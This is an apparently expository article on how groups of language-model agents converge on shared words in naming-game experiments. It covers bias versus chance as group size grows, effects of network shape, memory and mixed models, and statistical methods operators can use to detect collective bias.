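Two of Llama's word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", behaved differently. Small groups agreed on one word, but as groups grew beyond a certain size, a larger share of runs reached the 1,000-round limit with both words still in use.

For "less" and "more", Flint and colleagues calculated that agreement on either word is unstable. If nearly all the agents say one word, the few saying the other tend to gain followers, so a large group stays mixed. In a small group, all the agents can still end up saying the same word by chance, and the simulation then records agreement and stops. For "old" and "young", agreement on one of the words is unstable, and agreement on the other neither attracts nor repels the group.

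Passaro and colleagues raised the limit a hundredfold, to 100,000 rounds, and the two combinations of model and word pair still failed to reach agreement when any agent could meet any other. The other 42 combinations reached agreement in every run.

Qwen had a milder problem with "husband" and "wife", where a few runs in small groups failed to agree but large groups always agreed. In this case, agreement on the weak word neither attracts nor repels the group, so chance can keep a small group moving around near it, while large groups go to the strong word and stay there.

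For these two Llama pairs, small groups reach agreement by chance, and increasing the group's size prevents it. An operator who saw eight agents agree on "less" couldn't assume that 800 would agree on anything.

### How far these results apply

Each group in these experiments contained copies of a single model. Flint and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing mixed groups next. Their results make such groups hard to predict, since Qwen and GPT-4o favour opposite words in the pair "her" and "his", and the single-model runs don't show which would prevail.

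Choosing between two bare words is also far simpler than most of what agents do together. To check whether this matters, Flint and colleagues ran a conversational variant in which agents gave short reasons for their choices and remembered them. Neutral agents still formed biased groups, and the bias still grew with group size until the outcome became certain. The variant costs much more to run, so they tested fewer group sizes with less precision, and they say that reversal needs further testing. A different task could also change the agents' preferences, which the variant doesn't address.

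In the main experiments, an agent had to name its word before giving any reason. Flint and colleagues chose this order because the wording of a model's reasoning can introduce or amplify biases, which would make the source of those biases harder to find. But many deployed agents reason before they answer. An agent that first works out what its partners are likely to say might follow the majority more closely or respond more evenly to the two words. Either change would alter the crossover size.

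The choice of words may matter as well. Flint and colleagues picked pairs that other researchers had linked to social bias, so the results don't show how common strong collective biases are among file formats or variable names. But the Llama results for Q and M show that such biases aren't confined to socially loaded words.

Most of the size results come from simulated agents, so they depend on how well the probability tables represent the real models. Flint and colleagues compared the Phi-4 table with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 possible memories. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5% level, and about three would be expected by chance. The team also ran live groups for two Phi-4 pairs and one Llama pair, and the results agreed closely with the simulations. These live tests had 50 runs per group size for Phi-4 but only 20 for Llama. With 20 runs, a word's measured share can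 easily be off by 20 percentage points, so the Llama test could detect only a large error.

Flint and colleagues report the same general pattern with other memory lengths, other sampling temperatures, and equal rewards and penalties. This supports the claim that bias matters more in larger groups, but the crossover size may still change with the prompt or the temperature.

All four models came out in 2024 or early 2025, so they are old by the standards of December 2026. Passaro and colleagues used the probability tables from the earlier study, so their work doesn't show whether newer models behave the same way. Tanaka and *Who Is the Influencer?* both tested the more recent Claude Haiku 4.5, but with arbitrary labels and groups of at most 32. Those experiments show that chance can determine the winner in small groups, but they don't show that a bias takes over in large ones. Nobody appears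 to have published a repeat of the size experiments on the models that companies now deploy in groups of hundreds.

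## Adjusting for who talks to whom and what each agent sees

The formulas for copying and majority-following assume that any two agents are equally likely to meet and that each agent hears from one partner at a time. Deployed agents rarely interact this way. An orchestrator may exchange messages with hundreds of sub-agents that never contact one another, and some systems show every agent a list of what all the others chose. Under such conditions, a thousand agents can behave like a well-mixed group of twenty, settle on a different word than a well-mixed group would, or fail to agree.

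### Effective size on an uneven network

The voter model is the standard way to study copying on a network. At each step, a randomly chosen agent adopts the option of a randomly chosen neighbour. If every agent is linked to every other, this is essentially the neutral Moran process.

In 2005, Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, calculated what happens when some agents have many more links than others. Within a few rounds, an option's share becomes about the same among well-connected agents as among the rest. After that, the whole group drifts together as if it had

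effective size = N × (average number of links)² / (average of the squared number of links)

From an even split, the number of rounds to agreement is about 0.69 times the effective size. A few agents with very many links shrink the effective size because they raise the average squared number of links far more than the average number of links.

*Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, by Antal, Redner and Sood, gives one option an advantage s and finds that the effective size also replaces N in the formula for fixation probability. When s is small, the favoured option wins from an even split with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s × effective size/2)).

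Suppose five of 1,000 agents are hubs, each linked to all 995 ordinary agents, and there are no other links. The average number of links is 9.95 and the average of the squares is 4,975, so the effective size is 1,000 × 9.95²/4,975, or about 20. An option with a 1% advantage would win 99.3% of runs in a well-mixed group of 1,000. In this network it wins about 52%, because the ordinary agents all copy the same five hubs, so chance changes in the hubs' choices spread to everyone else.

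For a network of this shape with a hubs and b ordinary agents, Sood and Redner's formula reduces to 4ab/(a + b). A group in which one orchestrator relays choices among 300 sub-agents therefore has an effective size of about four. This applies when the orchestrator copies one sub-agent at a time. If it reads all 300 reports before choosing, much of the random variation averages out.

### Who starts the exchange

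In the voter model, the listener picks whom to copy, as when an agent looks up a colleague's file to see which format it uses. In other systems, the speaker picks who receives its message. Antal and colleagues compared these two rules with a third, in which the program picks a link at random and either of the linked agents may copy the other. The table shows all three rules applied to the network with five hubs.

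| Who picks | Effective size | Option with a 1% advantage wins from an even split | Hubs' option wins when all 995 others hold its rival, with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener | 20 | 52% | 50% |
| Neither (a random link) | 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| The speaker | 1,980 | over 99.9% | 0.0025% |

When listeners pick whom to hear from, many agents copy a hub before the hub copies anyone, so five hubs have as much influence as the other 995 agents combined. When speakers pick whom to talk to, the ordinary agents overwrite each hub's choice about 199 times a round, so its initial choice soon disappears.

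The last row shows a network that strengthens selection. Antal and colleagues credit the discovery that networks can do this to Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, whose 2005 paper began evolutionary graph theory, the study of how a network changes an option's chance of taking over. In the five-hub network, an option can spread from one ordinary agent to another only through a hub, and its advantage counts at both steps. The effect depends on the pattern of links. Antal and colleagues find that the speaker-first rule leaves the effective size at N when links form without regard to how many each agent already has.

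The listener-first formula also assumes such random linking, although it happens to be accurate for the five-hub network. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) tested how much the assumption matters by simulating two kinds of network with the same spread of links. In only one kind were neighbours' numbers of links correlated. The two kinds took times within 15% of each other to reach agreement.

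Networks with one-way links are harder to adjust for. For example, a sub-agent may read the orchestrator's instructions while the orchestrator never reads the sub-agent's notes. According to *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (2025), times to agreement are still poorly understood when links run one way and some agents have many more links than others.

If agents simply copy and all have the same number of links, the three rules give each option the same odds of winning as in a well-mixed group of the same size. Agreement can still take much longer when agents have few links. On a ring, where each agent copies only its two neighbours, the number of rounds needed grows as N² instead of N.

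### Language-model policies on large networks

Language-model agents don't simply copy, so Passaro and colleagues ran their simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network:

- a fully connected one, equivalent to a well-mixed group
- an uneven one with an average of 8.6 links per agent and some large hubs
- a nearly even one with an average of 4.8 links
- a random one in which every agent has exactly four links

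The averages are for groups of 10,000.

These networks are much less extreme than the five-hub example. Even under the listener-first rule, the uneven network of 10,000 agents would drift about as much as a group of 4,600. If only effective size mattered, this reduction would rarely change the winner in groups this large.

For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the word that won most runs was the same on every network and at every size.

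Both exceptions came from GPT-4o. In fully connected groups, "she" nearly always beat "he". When each agent had only four links, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. Similarly, "tall" won at least 99.5% of fully connected runs, but "short" won at least 94.5% when each agent had four links.

Chance can't explain these reversals, because its effects should shrink as groups grow, but the reversals got larger. Using an effective size for N in the formulas can't explain them either, because changing N never changes which word is favoured.

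The likely cause is that agents on a sparse network keep meeting the same partners. Passaro and colleagues show mathematically that if the links changed at random before every exchange, a group with four links per agent would follow the same equations as a well-mixed one, so keeping the same neighbours must matter. An agent that repeatedly meets the same four partners will build up different memories from one whose partners keep changing, and a model's bias can depend on what its agents remember. An operator who tests a model in a well-mixed group could correctly identify a strong bias and still predict the wrong word for a sparse network.

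### Slower agreement, and agreement where there was none

For GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Qwen, fully connected groups generally agreed fastest and groups with four links per agent slowest. Among 10,000 Qwen agents, four links per agent made agreement 1.3 to 12.2 times slower, depending on the word pair. With sixteen links, the slowdown was below a factor of two for every pair, and with 256 it nearly disappeared. Llama didn't follow this pattern, and for three of its word pairs the order of the networks was reversed.

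Hubs were only slightly ahead of everyone else. In a typical case on the uneven network, hubs had taken part in about eight times as many exchanges as poorly connected agents by the time each reached the same success rate. A hub's extra experience helps only a little while its many neighbours still disagree.

Passaro and colleagues isolated the effect of lasting neighbours with a control in which the program redrew all the links before every exchange. Each agent kept the same number of links but lost its regular partners. The agents then reached agreement 14% sooner in the median case and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases. With fixed links, small neighbourhoods can agree on a word that the rest of the group doesn't use, and these local agreements delay a wider one.

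Lasting neighbours had the opposite effect for Llama on the pair "old" and "young", which never led to agreement in large well-mixed groups. With four links per agent, every run ended in agreement, typically after 64 rounds with 1,000 agents and 79 with 100,000. The nearly even network also produced agreement in every run, but the uneven one did so in only 7% of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with more. When the program redrew the links, changing each agent's partners but not the number of links, no run on the four-link or nearly even network reached agreement.

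For "less" and "more", sparse links helped only smaller groups agree. Groups of 200 agents took an average of 87 rounds to agree when each agent had four links, and about 189,000 rounds when everyone could meet everyone. With four links per agent, only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents reached agreement, and no runs with larger groups did.

### Memory and clusters in groups of 16

Passaro and colleagues kept every agent's memory at five exchanges. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied both memory and network shape. They ran 432 live games in which 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose among ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten exchanges. Each agent had three neighbours. Four of the eight networks had short paths between agents, and the other four had longer paths and tended to divide into clusters.

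Longer memory left more letters in use at the end on both kinds of network, and clustered networks kept more letters than short-path ones. The effect of memory on speed depended on the network. The table gives the typical time, in rounds of 16 exchanges, until the number of letters in use stopped falling.

| Exchanges remembered | Short-path networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 rounds | 58 rounds |
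| 10 | 38 rounds | 12 rounds |

The clustered groups with long memories settled fastest, but often on several letters at once. Within a cluster, an agent keeps encountering the same letter, and a long memory makes it harder for a different letter from outside to replace it. Agents that linked clusters had the lowest success rates, because their neighbours used different letters.

In clustered networks with the longest memory, 89% of exchanges near the end were matches, even though the group as a whole hadn't agreed. An operator who looks only at success between partners could miss that lack of agreement. Each cluster had in effect become a small group of its own, with its own chance of settling on an accidental choice.

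Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that a rule favouring the letter an agent's partners had used most often fitted the agent's choices better than a rule favouring whichever letter had earned it the most points. This is further evidence that agents follow the majority in their memory.

When shown 240 of the remembered histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini made the same choice as Gemini about 95% and 94% of the time, respectively. Small differences can still build up over many exchanges, so this doesn't show that whole groups would behave alike. Each game also stopped after 100 rounds, so some groups that were still divided might have agreed later.

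### When agents see the whole group

An agent in the naming game sees only what its recent partners said. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, then asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory. The opinions were the letters "k" and "z", and the program swapped their meanings at random to cancel any preference for one letter.

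For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing option A followed the curve

½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is A's lead, its share minus its rival's, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. If A leads 55% to 45%, m is 0.1. With β = 2, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so A's lead grows. With β = 0.5, it chooses A only 52.5% of the time, and the lead shrinks. A lead can grow from an even split only if β is greater than 1.

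Full agreement requires a larger β. Even when everyone else supports A, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). The expected number of agents who do so is below one only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

In most models, β also fell as the list grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that full agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. These limits are rough because the measured times to agreement come from only five runs at most group sizes and one run at 1,000.

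In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement on six models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. These two reliably followed even a narrow majority at every size tested. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β fell as the list grew. These three still recognised a 75% majority but became less sensitive to small leads. When Itkin added the tally of opinions to GPT-4o's prompt, β stopped falling and the size limit disappeared.

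Itkin concludes that the limit comes from misreading long lists. The tally experiment shows that giving agents a clear count fixes the problem, but it doesn't show that they can't count. In a control by De Marzo and colleagues, models that were poor at following the majority could still identify the more common letter in a long list when asked to. GPT-4o also did this consistently in Itkin's control, so it may be able to find the majority but fail to do so when the prompt asks only for its opinion.

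The two studies also use different standards for whether a group can agree. Itkin's is that β stays above 1, so DeepSeek's model, with a β of about 1.9 at every group size, has no limit. By De Marzo and colleagues' standard, its limit would be about 45 agents. Once a larger group settled, about 97% of its agents would be on one option at any given moment and the rest would be straying. That may be good enough for choosing a plan but not for a file format that every agent must use.

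### Why this limit is not the crossover size

De Marzo and colleagues found a limit on the size at which a group can still reach full agreement, whereas the crossover size is the size at which the winner becomes predictable. The 2024 experiment had no crossover because the program cancelled the agents' bias, so either option could win at any size.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used the same set-up without cancelling the bias. The curve still fitted nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions they tested when they replaced m with m + h, where h is the bias expressed as an extra lead. Applying the majority-following calculation to this curve gives a crossover size of about (β − 1)/(β²h²), and the limit for full agreement is about e^(2β).

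Suppose h is 0.02, which has the same effect as a two-point lead. With β = 2, full agreement becomes impractical beyond about 55 agents, but the crossover is at about 625. At that size the favoured option usually gains a large majority, though a few agents keep straying. With β = 4, the crossover is at about 470 agents and the limit for full agreement is near 3,000. Which size a growing group reaches first therefore depends on β.

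The size limit also depends on what agents see. Passaro and colleagues' groups of 100,000 agents usually reached agreement because each agent interpreted only five remembered exchanges, however large the group was. Replacing private messages with a long shared list could introduce a size limit, even with the same model and number of agents.

### Groups that mix models

All these groups contained copies of a single model. In a mixed group, some agents may change their minds more easily than others, which affects which preference the group settles on.

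In the copying model, if agents have different adaptation rates (α) and no bias, a label's chance of winning is still an average of their starting beliefs, but each agent's weight is proportional to 1/α. Suppose half the agents have α = 0.1 and start with A, while the other half have α = 0.8 and start with B. The slower half has eight times the weight, so A wins 89% of runs. This happens because the slower agents keep their label for longer while the others adopt it, not because they speak more often or more persuasively.

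In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found that the listener matters more than the speaker in real models too. They tested seven open models on three tasks, such as deciding whether a statement was sarcastic. When two agents disagreed, the listener saw the speaker's answer and explanation, then answered again. The average shift varied about twice as much between listening models as between speaking models.

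How consistently a model answered alone didn't predict how firmly it would hold its view with others. Google's Gemma 27B usually gave the same answer every time alone, yet was the model most easily swayed by others. Size was also a poor guide, since larger models had no consistent advantage when paired with smaller ones from the same family.

Mixing models made some agents easier to influence and others harder. Llama 70B shifted 13% to 27% more in response to other models than to copies of itself, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B shifted 17% to 79% less. Part of this difference may come from the choice of texts. Two copies of a model can disagree only about texts on which that model sometimes changes its answer, whereas different models can disagree even when each always gives the same answer.

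These scores can't be used directly as adaptation rates for a naming game, because the tasks had correct answers, the agents gave reasons, and each pair had only one exchange. Some agents also became more confident in their original answer after hearing a different one, which no value of α between 0 and 1 can represent. To find out which word would win, an operator would have to run the mixed group with the same proportions of each model and the same links as in the deployment.

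## Testing a small group: how to tell chance from bias

To tell whether eight agents chose one of two file-naming schemes by chance or because of a bias, an operator needs many runs, a comparison with labels that no agent has reason to prefer, and rules, fixed in advance, for interpreting the results. The six steps below are in order because each depends on the ones before it.

### Step 1: Decide what counts as agreement

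Researchers use different rules to decide when a group has agreed. Flint and colleagues require 98% of recent exchanges to be matches, while Tanaka requires a polarization of 0.9. If all agents say the leading label with the same probability, the first rule requires that label to have a share of about 99%, and the second about 95%. The rule also affects how long agreement seems to take. By Tanaka's mean-field formula, a group with two labels takes 43% longer to reach a polarization of 0.95 than to reach 0.9.

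With more than two options, the rule matters even more. Early in the games run by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, the typical group had narrowed ten letters to three or fewer, but only a minority had settled on one. An operator who chose the rule after seeing these runs could report either quick progress or a general failure to agree.

The operator should also set a time limit in advance and record three outcomes: A won, B won, or the group didn't agree. If 30 runs end on A, 10 end on B and 60 end without agreement, "A won 75% of runs" counts only the 40 that reached agreement and leaves out the most common result.

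One way to check a rule for agreement is to apply it to agents that never hear from one another. If eight agents each toss a coin every round, they will all give the same answer in about one round in 128. A rule that counts a single unanimous round as agreement therefore has a 21% chance of finding agreement at least once in 30 rounds. Requiring the same unanimous answer two rounds in a row cuts that chance to about 0.1%.

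### Step 2: Run a neutral control

The next test replaces the two file-naming schemes with two random strings and keeps everything else the same. It shuffles the order of the strings before every exchange and measures opinions with separate queries whose answers no agent remembers. If the set-up is fair, each string should win about half the runs.

It is best to draw new strings for every run, so that a model's preferences for particular strings don't add up across runs. A model can treat even random strings differently once it has some history, as the raw version of Llama 3.1 did. If an imbalance remains with new strings, such as the string the software stores first winning more often, the fault is probably in the software or the prompt.

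It isn't a sign of bias if the first string said in a run wins more than half the time. This will happen even in an unbiased group, because early choices have the most influence.

Without a neutral control, it can be hard to tell what caused a change. Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a game in which they could donate to one another, for ten generations. The better-scoring half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after hearing the survivors' advice. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. But new agents might have tended to write more or less cooperative strategies even if survival had been random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design couldn't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) added a condition without selection for this reason.

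### Step 3: Measure a single agent with empty and filled memories

Querying an agent with an empty memory measures its individual bias, but detecting a small bias takes many queries. An operator needs about 78,000 to tell 50.5% from 50% with 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting the bias if it exists) and a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 40,000 queries, the bias would be two standard errors in size, and the operator would miss it about half the time.

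If the provider exposes the model's token probabilities, the operator can read them instead of sampling many answers. Flint and colleagues made the model give its answer at a fixed place in its output, so they could read the probability of each word there. The readings should cover both menu orders and use the same temperature as the group runs. This works less well for an agent that reasons before it answers, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it happened to write. For such an agent, the operator has to sample many complete answers.

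The second half of this step is to fill the agent's memory with past exchanges and query it again. Each memory needs a mirror image, with the two options swapped throughout, and an unbiased agent's probabilities should swap too. Biases can be much easier to detect with a filled memory. About 22 queries for each of the two memories would be enough to detect the widest gap Ashery and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1, about 40 percentage points.

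An operator who doesn't test a model with filled memories may conclude that it is neutral and then find that every group picks the same word, as happened with Llama 3.1.

It is also worth checking that the agent understands its memory, since an agent that misreads it may look neutral because its answers are erratic. Flint and colleagues gave each model 100 random histories and asked about the rules, the order of events and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%. The models were worst at counting how often a player had chosen a word, which matters for a task that depends on noticing a majority.

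Even careful single-agent measurements may not predict what a group will do, especially if the group mixes models. *Who Is the Influencer?* leaves open whether anyone can measure, without running the group, how strongly a model asserts its majority label.

### Step 4: Repeat whole runs

Once agents have interacted, their choices are no longer independent, so each run counts as one observation. If five groups of 24 agents all settle on the same scheme, the operator has five observations, not 120. Five tosses of a fair coin will all land the same way one time in 16, so even this result is weak evidence of bias.

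The number of runs needed depends on how often the favoured option wins. If its true share of wins is p, the approximate number is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm in either direction at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For p = 0.6, the required number of runs is (0.98 + 0.412)²/0.01, or about 194.

| Favoured option's true share of wins | Runs needed to tell it from a fair coin |
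|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

With eight agents and 30 rounds per run, 194 runs come to about 47,000 exchanges. Running that many is expensive, but a test with fewer runs may miss a bias that would decide the outcome in a larger group.

If an option wins all 20 runs, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true win rate is above about 86%, because an option that wins 86% of the time has a 5% chance of winning 20 runs in a row. Raising that lower limit to 95% takes 59 straight wins. An even split is weak evidence of neutrality, because after 10 wins in 20 runs the true win rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

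The operator should fix the number of runs beforehand. Checking the result five times along the way and stopping as soon as it looks significant raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Testing many pairs of options also makes a false alarm more likely. With eleven unbiased pairs, there is a 43% chance that at least one will appear biased at the 5% level.

Runs must also be independent, so each needs new memories and a new random seed. If two runs begin with the same agents making the same choices in the same order, they probably share a seed and count as one run.

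### Step 5: Repeat at three or more sizes

Testing a single group size can show that a bias exists, but not how its effect changes as groups grow. The table lists the main patterns to look for.

| What happens as groups grow | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each option keeps winning about half the runs | There is no bias, or it is too weak to show at these sizes |
| One option keeps winning the same share, above half | Agents copy, and the bias affects only their first choices |
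| One option wins a growing share | Bias increasingly outweighs chance |
| The leading option changes | Agents' first choices favour one option and their later responses favour the other |
| Fewer runs reach agreement | Agreement is unstable, or agents struggle to follow a large group |

Testing only two group sizes can easily miss a change in direction. The Llama groups that switched from "straight" to "gay" did so at six agents, so a test with groups of three and five would not have shown the change.

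Testing a third group size also helps to distinguish copying from majority-following. Suppose an option wins 60% of runs with eight agents. By the formulas for the two rules, it should win 84% of runs with 32 agents if they copy and 69% if they follow the majority. With 128 agents, the figures are 99.8% and 84%. These differences are easier to see when the sizes increase by a constant factor, such as 8, 32 and 128, than when they are close together, such as 8, 10 and 12.

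The operator needs about 82 runs at each of two group sizes to show that a 60% win rate at one differs from an 80% win rate at the other.

Everything else should stay the same, including the prompt, the memory length and the number of rounds. A common mistake is to give every group the same total number of exchanges. With 240 exchanges, each of eight agents listens 30 times on average, but most of 800 agents never listen. The larger group will look undecided only because it has barely started.

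### Step 6: Check how time to agreement grows

How long a group takes to agree helps show which rule its agents follow. If agents copy, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the group size N. If they follow the majority, it grows only logarithmically, so each fourfold increase in N adds about the same number of rounds. That number depends on how strongly they follow the majority. Suppose eight agents typically take 20 rounds. If 32 agents took 80 rounds and 128 took 320, that would suggest copying. If 32 agents took 24 rounds and 128 took 28, that would suggest majority-following.

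These times should be measured with the neutral strings. With the real options, a biased option can spread through a large group of copying agents in a time that hardly depends on the group's size, so the agents may appear to follow the majority when they only copy. Quick agreement is not evidence of bias, since a group that follows the majority agrees quickly even when both options are equally likely to win.

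Confusing rounds with exchanges can make majority-following look like copying. The number of exchanges grows as N² under copying and as N log N under majority-following. On a chart, N log N looks almost like a straight line, which is what copying produces when time is counted in rounds. *Who Is the Influencer?*, for example, reports a 14- to 19-fold increase in exchanges for mixed groups, but this is only a 1.8- to 2.4-fold increase in rounds, compared with eightfold under copying.

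Leaving out runs that reach the time limit makes large groups look faster than they are, a problem that affects Tanaka's times. Reporting the median and counting every unfinished run as longer than the limit avoids this, as long as more than half the runs finish.

### Testing the record of a run

Counting winners leaves out how each option's share changed before the end. Population geneticists have developed tests that use that whole record. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013) proposed the simplest, the frequency increment test, in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* because an older test produced far too many false alarms.

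The test relies on the fact that drift is as likely to raise a share as to lower it. Large movements are more likely when the share is near 50% and when more time has passed, so the test first puts all the changes on a common scale. If the share goes from v₀ to v₁ between times t₀ and t₁, the rescaled change is

Y = (v₁ − v₀) / √(2v₀(1 − v₀)(t₁ − t₀))

Under drift, these values average zero and roughly follow a bell curve. An ordinary t-test then shows whether their observed average is too far from zero to be due to chance. The table gives two invented runs that start and end at the same shares.

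| Round | Share of A, steady run | Share of A, jagged run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 54% | 60% |
| 20 | 57% | 52% |
| 30 | 62% | 66% |
| 40 | 64% | 58% |
| 50 | 70% | 70% |

In the steady run, the first rescaled change is 0.04/√5, or 0.018. The five changes average 0.018 with a standard error of 0.003, which gives a t-value of 5.5 and a p-value of about 0.005. Drift alone would rarely produce such a consistent rise. The jagged run has almost the same average but a standard error of 0.022, so its p-value is about 0.48. The size of the swings shows how strong drift is, so the test works without knowing the population size.

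The test needs at least three points in time, and it works poorly if selection is very weak or very strong. Weak selection is hard to distinguish from random changes, and strong selection can finish the takeover before there are enough measurements. Small groups of agents often agree within a few rounds, so there can be too few measurements even without a bias. Measurement error also weakens the test. Feder and colleagues found that it missed more real cases of selection when each share came from a sample of 100 individuals or fewer, and polling eight agents once gives a sample of eight. Reading token probabilities instead would avoid this error.

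A more basic problem with agents is that the test detects departures from neutral copying, and majority-following is one. In an unbiased group that follows the majority, whichever option gets ahead by chance will rise steadily, much like A in the steady run. The operator would be right to reject drift as the only force but wrong to conclude that the model favours A.

The solution is to combine runs by taking one early change from each, always for the same option, and applying the t-test to these values. Without a bias, A will rise in about half the runs and fall in the others, so the average change will be near zero even if agents follow the majority. Feder and colleagues combined repeated measurements in a similar way for yeast populations measured at only two points in time. Combining runs this way can also reduce the number needed, because the size of an early lead carries more information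 than which option won. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 120 runs could replace 194.

### What happened when linguists used the test

Linguists have already applied the increment test to conventions. In *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016, published in *Nature* in 2017), Ahern, Newberry and colleagues examined 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They rejected drift for six verbs at the 5% level. Four of the six were moving towards the irregular form, such as "snuck" in place of "sneaked", although many linguists had expected verbs to become more regular. Drift alone would produce about two such results among 36 verbs, so some of the six may be false alarms.

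Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* and found that the results for individual verbs depended on how they grouped the texts into periods. Most groupings showed signs of selection in three to seven verbs, which supports the overall finding. But only four verbs showed these signs in most groupings, and the results for many others changed with the length of the periods.

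Grouping data into longer periods and averaging each one smooths out random swings, which can make drift look like a steady trend. In simulations without selection, Karjus and colleagues found a false alarm rate of about 5% in the ungrouped data and a higher rate after grouping. Clark shows a jagged neutral run that becomes a smooth takeover curve when averaged in five blocks.

Agents leave a record of every message, so an operator doesn't have to fill gaps in the record as linguists do. But the operator still has to choose how often to measure shares, such as after every exchange, every round or every ten rounds. It is safest to fix this interval in advance and then check whether other intervals give the same answer.

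Karjus and colleagues also show that the test can miss selection that changes direction. If a form first gains and then loses an advantage, its rise and fall cancel out. The same could happen in a group that favours one word in its first choices and another in its later responses.

The increment test assumes that changes follow a bell curve. This assumption fails near 0% and 100%, where a share has little room to move in one direction. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) uses a newer method that allows for an option dying out or taking over completely. The method finds the population size and selection strength that make the observed record most likely. A selection strength of s multiplies an option's odds by e^s, as Tanaka's tilt does, so the method would suit agents that copy with a small constant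 bias. It would suit majority-following agents less well, because an option's advantage among them depends on whether it is ahead.

Another problem is that the strength of drift may change during a run, for instance if agents join or leave. *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies* (Nishino, 2013) handles this in genetics by comparing a gene with others that are not under selection. An operator could similarly have the same agents name a second object with random strings, which would show how strong drift was at each point in the run.

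No one appears to have published results from using these tests on groups of language-model agents. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026), which is among the closest work, develops a theory of drift and selection for text that models produce and then learn from. The theory predicts how given rules will change the text, but an operator has to infer the rules from a record. Until someone tries the tests on agents whose bias is known, counting winners over many runs is the safer method.

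### Separating influence from a shared default

Two agents may agree without influencing each other, because both return to their model's default opinion. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) tried to measure how much mutual influence and this default bias each contribute.

The researchers gave two copies of a model similar or opposing opinions on a statement such as "Pizza is better than sushi", using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The agents then argued for five rounds, and the researchers measured their opinions after each round. They repeated this with six models, twelve topics and every combination of starting opinions.

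Their statistical model divides each change of opinion into four pulls:

- towards the partner's opinion (interaction)
- towards the model's default opinion on the topic (topic bias)
- towards "agree", whatever the statement says (agreement bias)
- towards the first speaker's opening position (anchoring bias)

To see why the range of starting opinions matters, suppose two agents start at −2 and +2. If each moves a quarter of the way to the other, they reach −1 and +1. If they ignore each other and move halfway to a default of 1.5, they reach −0.25 and 1.75. The gap shrinks from 4 to 2 in both cases, but the midpoint stays at zero in the first and rises to 0.75 in the second. A researcher who measures only the gap therefore can't tell them apart. To separate agreement bias from topic bias, Brockers and colleagues also asked about the opposite of each statement. An agent with a real opinion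 should reverse its answer, while one that just tends to agree won't.

In all six models, topic bias alone explained more of the opinion changes than any other single pull. Interaction usually came second. It tended to be stronger than topic bias in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models, but these also changed their opinions least, so their result reflects weak biases more than strong influence. Agreement bias ranged from about as strong as topic bias in Llama to slightly negative in Qwen.

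These discussions had only two agents, and the agents had strong defaults from training on most topics, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to naming games. An operator can still use the method to test how far the outcome depends on what agents hear, by starting some groups with a majority for A and others with an equal majority for B. If both kinds of group end on A, the bias can overcome a majority of that size. If each keeps its starting option, the group's history matters more than the bias.

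### What agreement does not show

These steps help explain why a group agreed, but they don't show that its answer is good. Tanaka notes that a group can become unanimous by chance, through drift, without combining any information. A consistent winner doesn't prove sound reasoning either, because copies of one model share the same errors.

Adding agents helps only if they are more often right than wrong. Suppose each agent has a 45% chance of choosing the better of two plans, and the group votes without discussion. The majority vote of 101 agents will be right about 16% of the time, and that of 1,001 agents less than 0.1% of the time. The larger group is more consistent because it chooses the worse plan more often. Interaction can make this worse by filling each agent's memory with examples of others making the same mistake.

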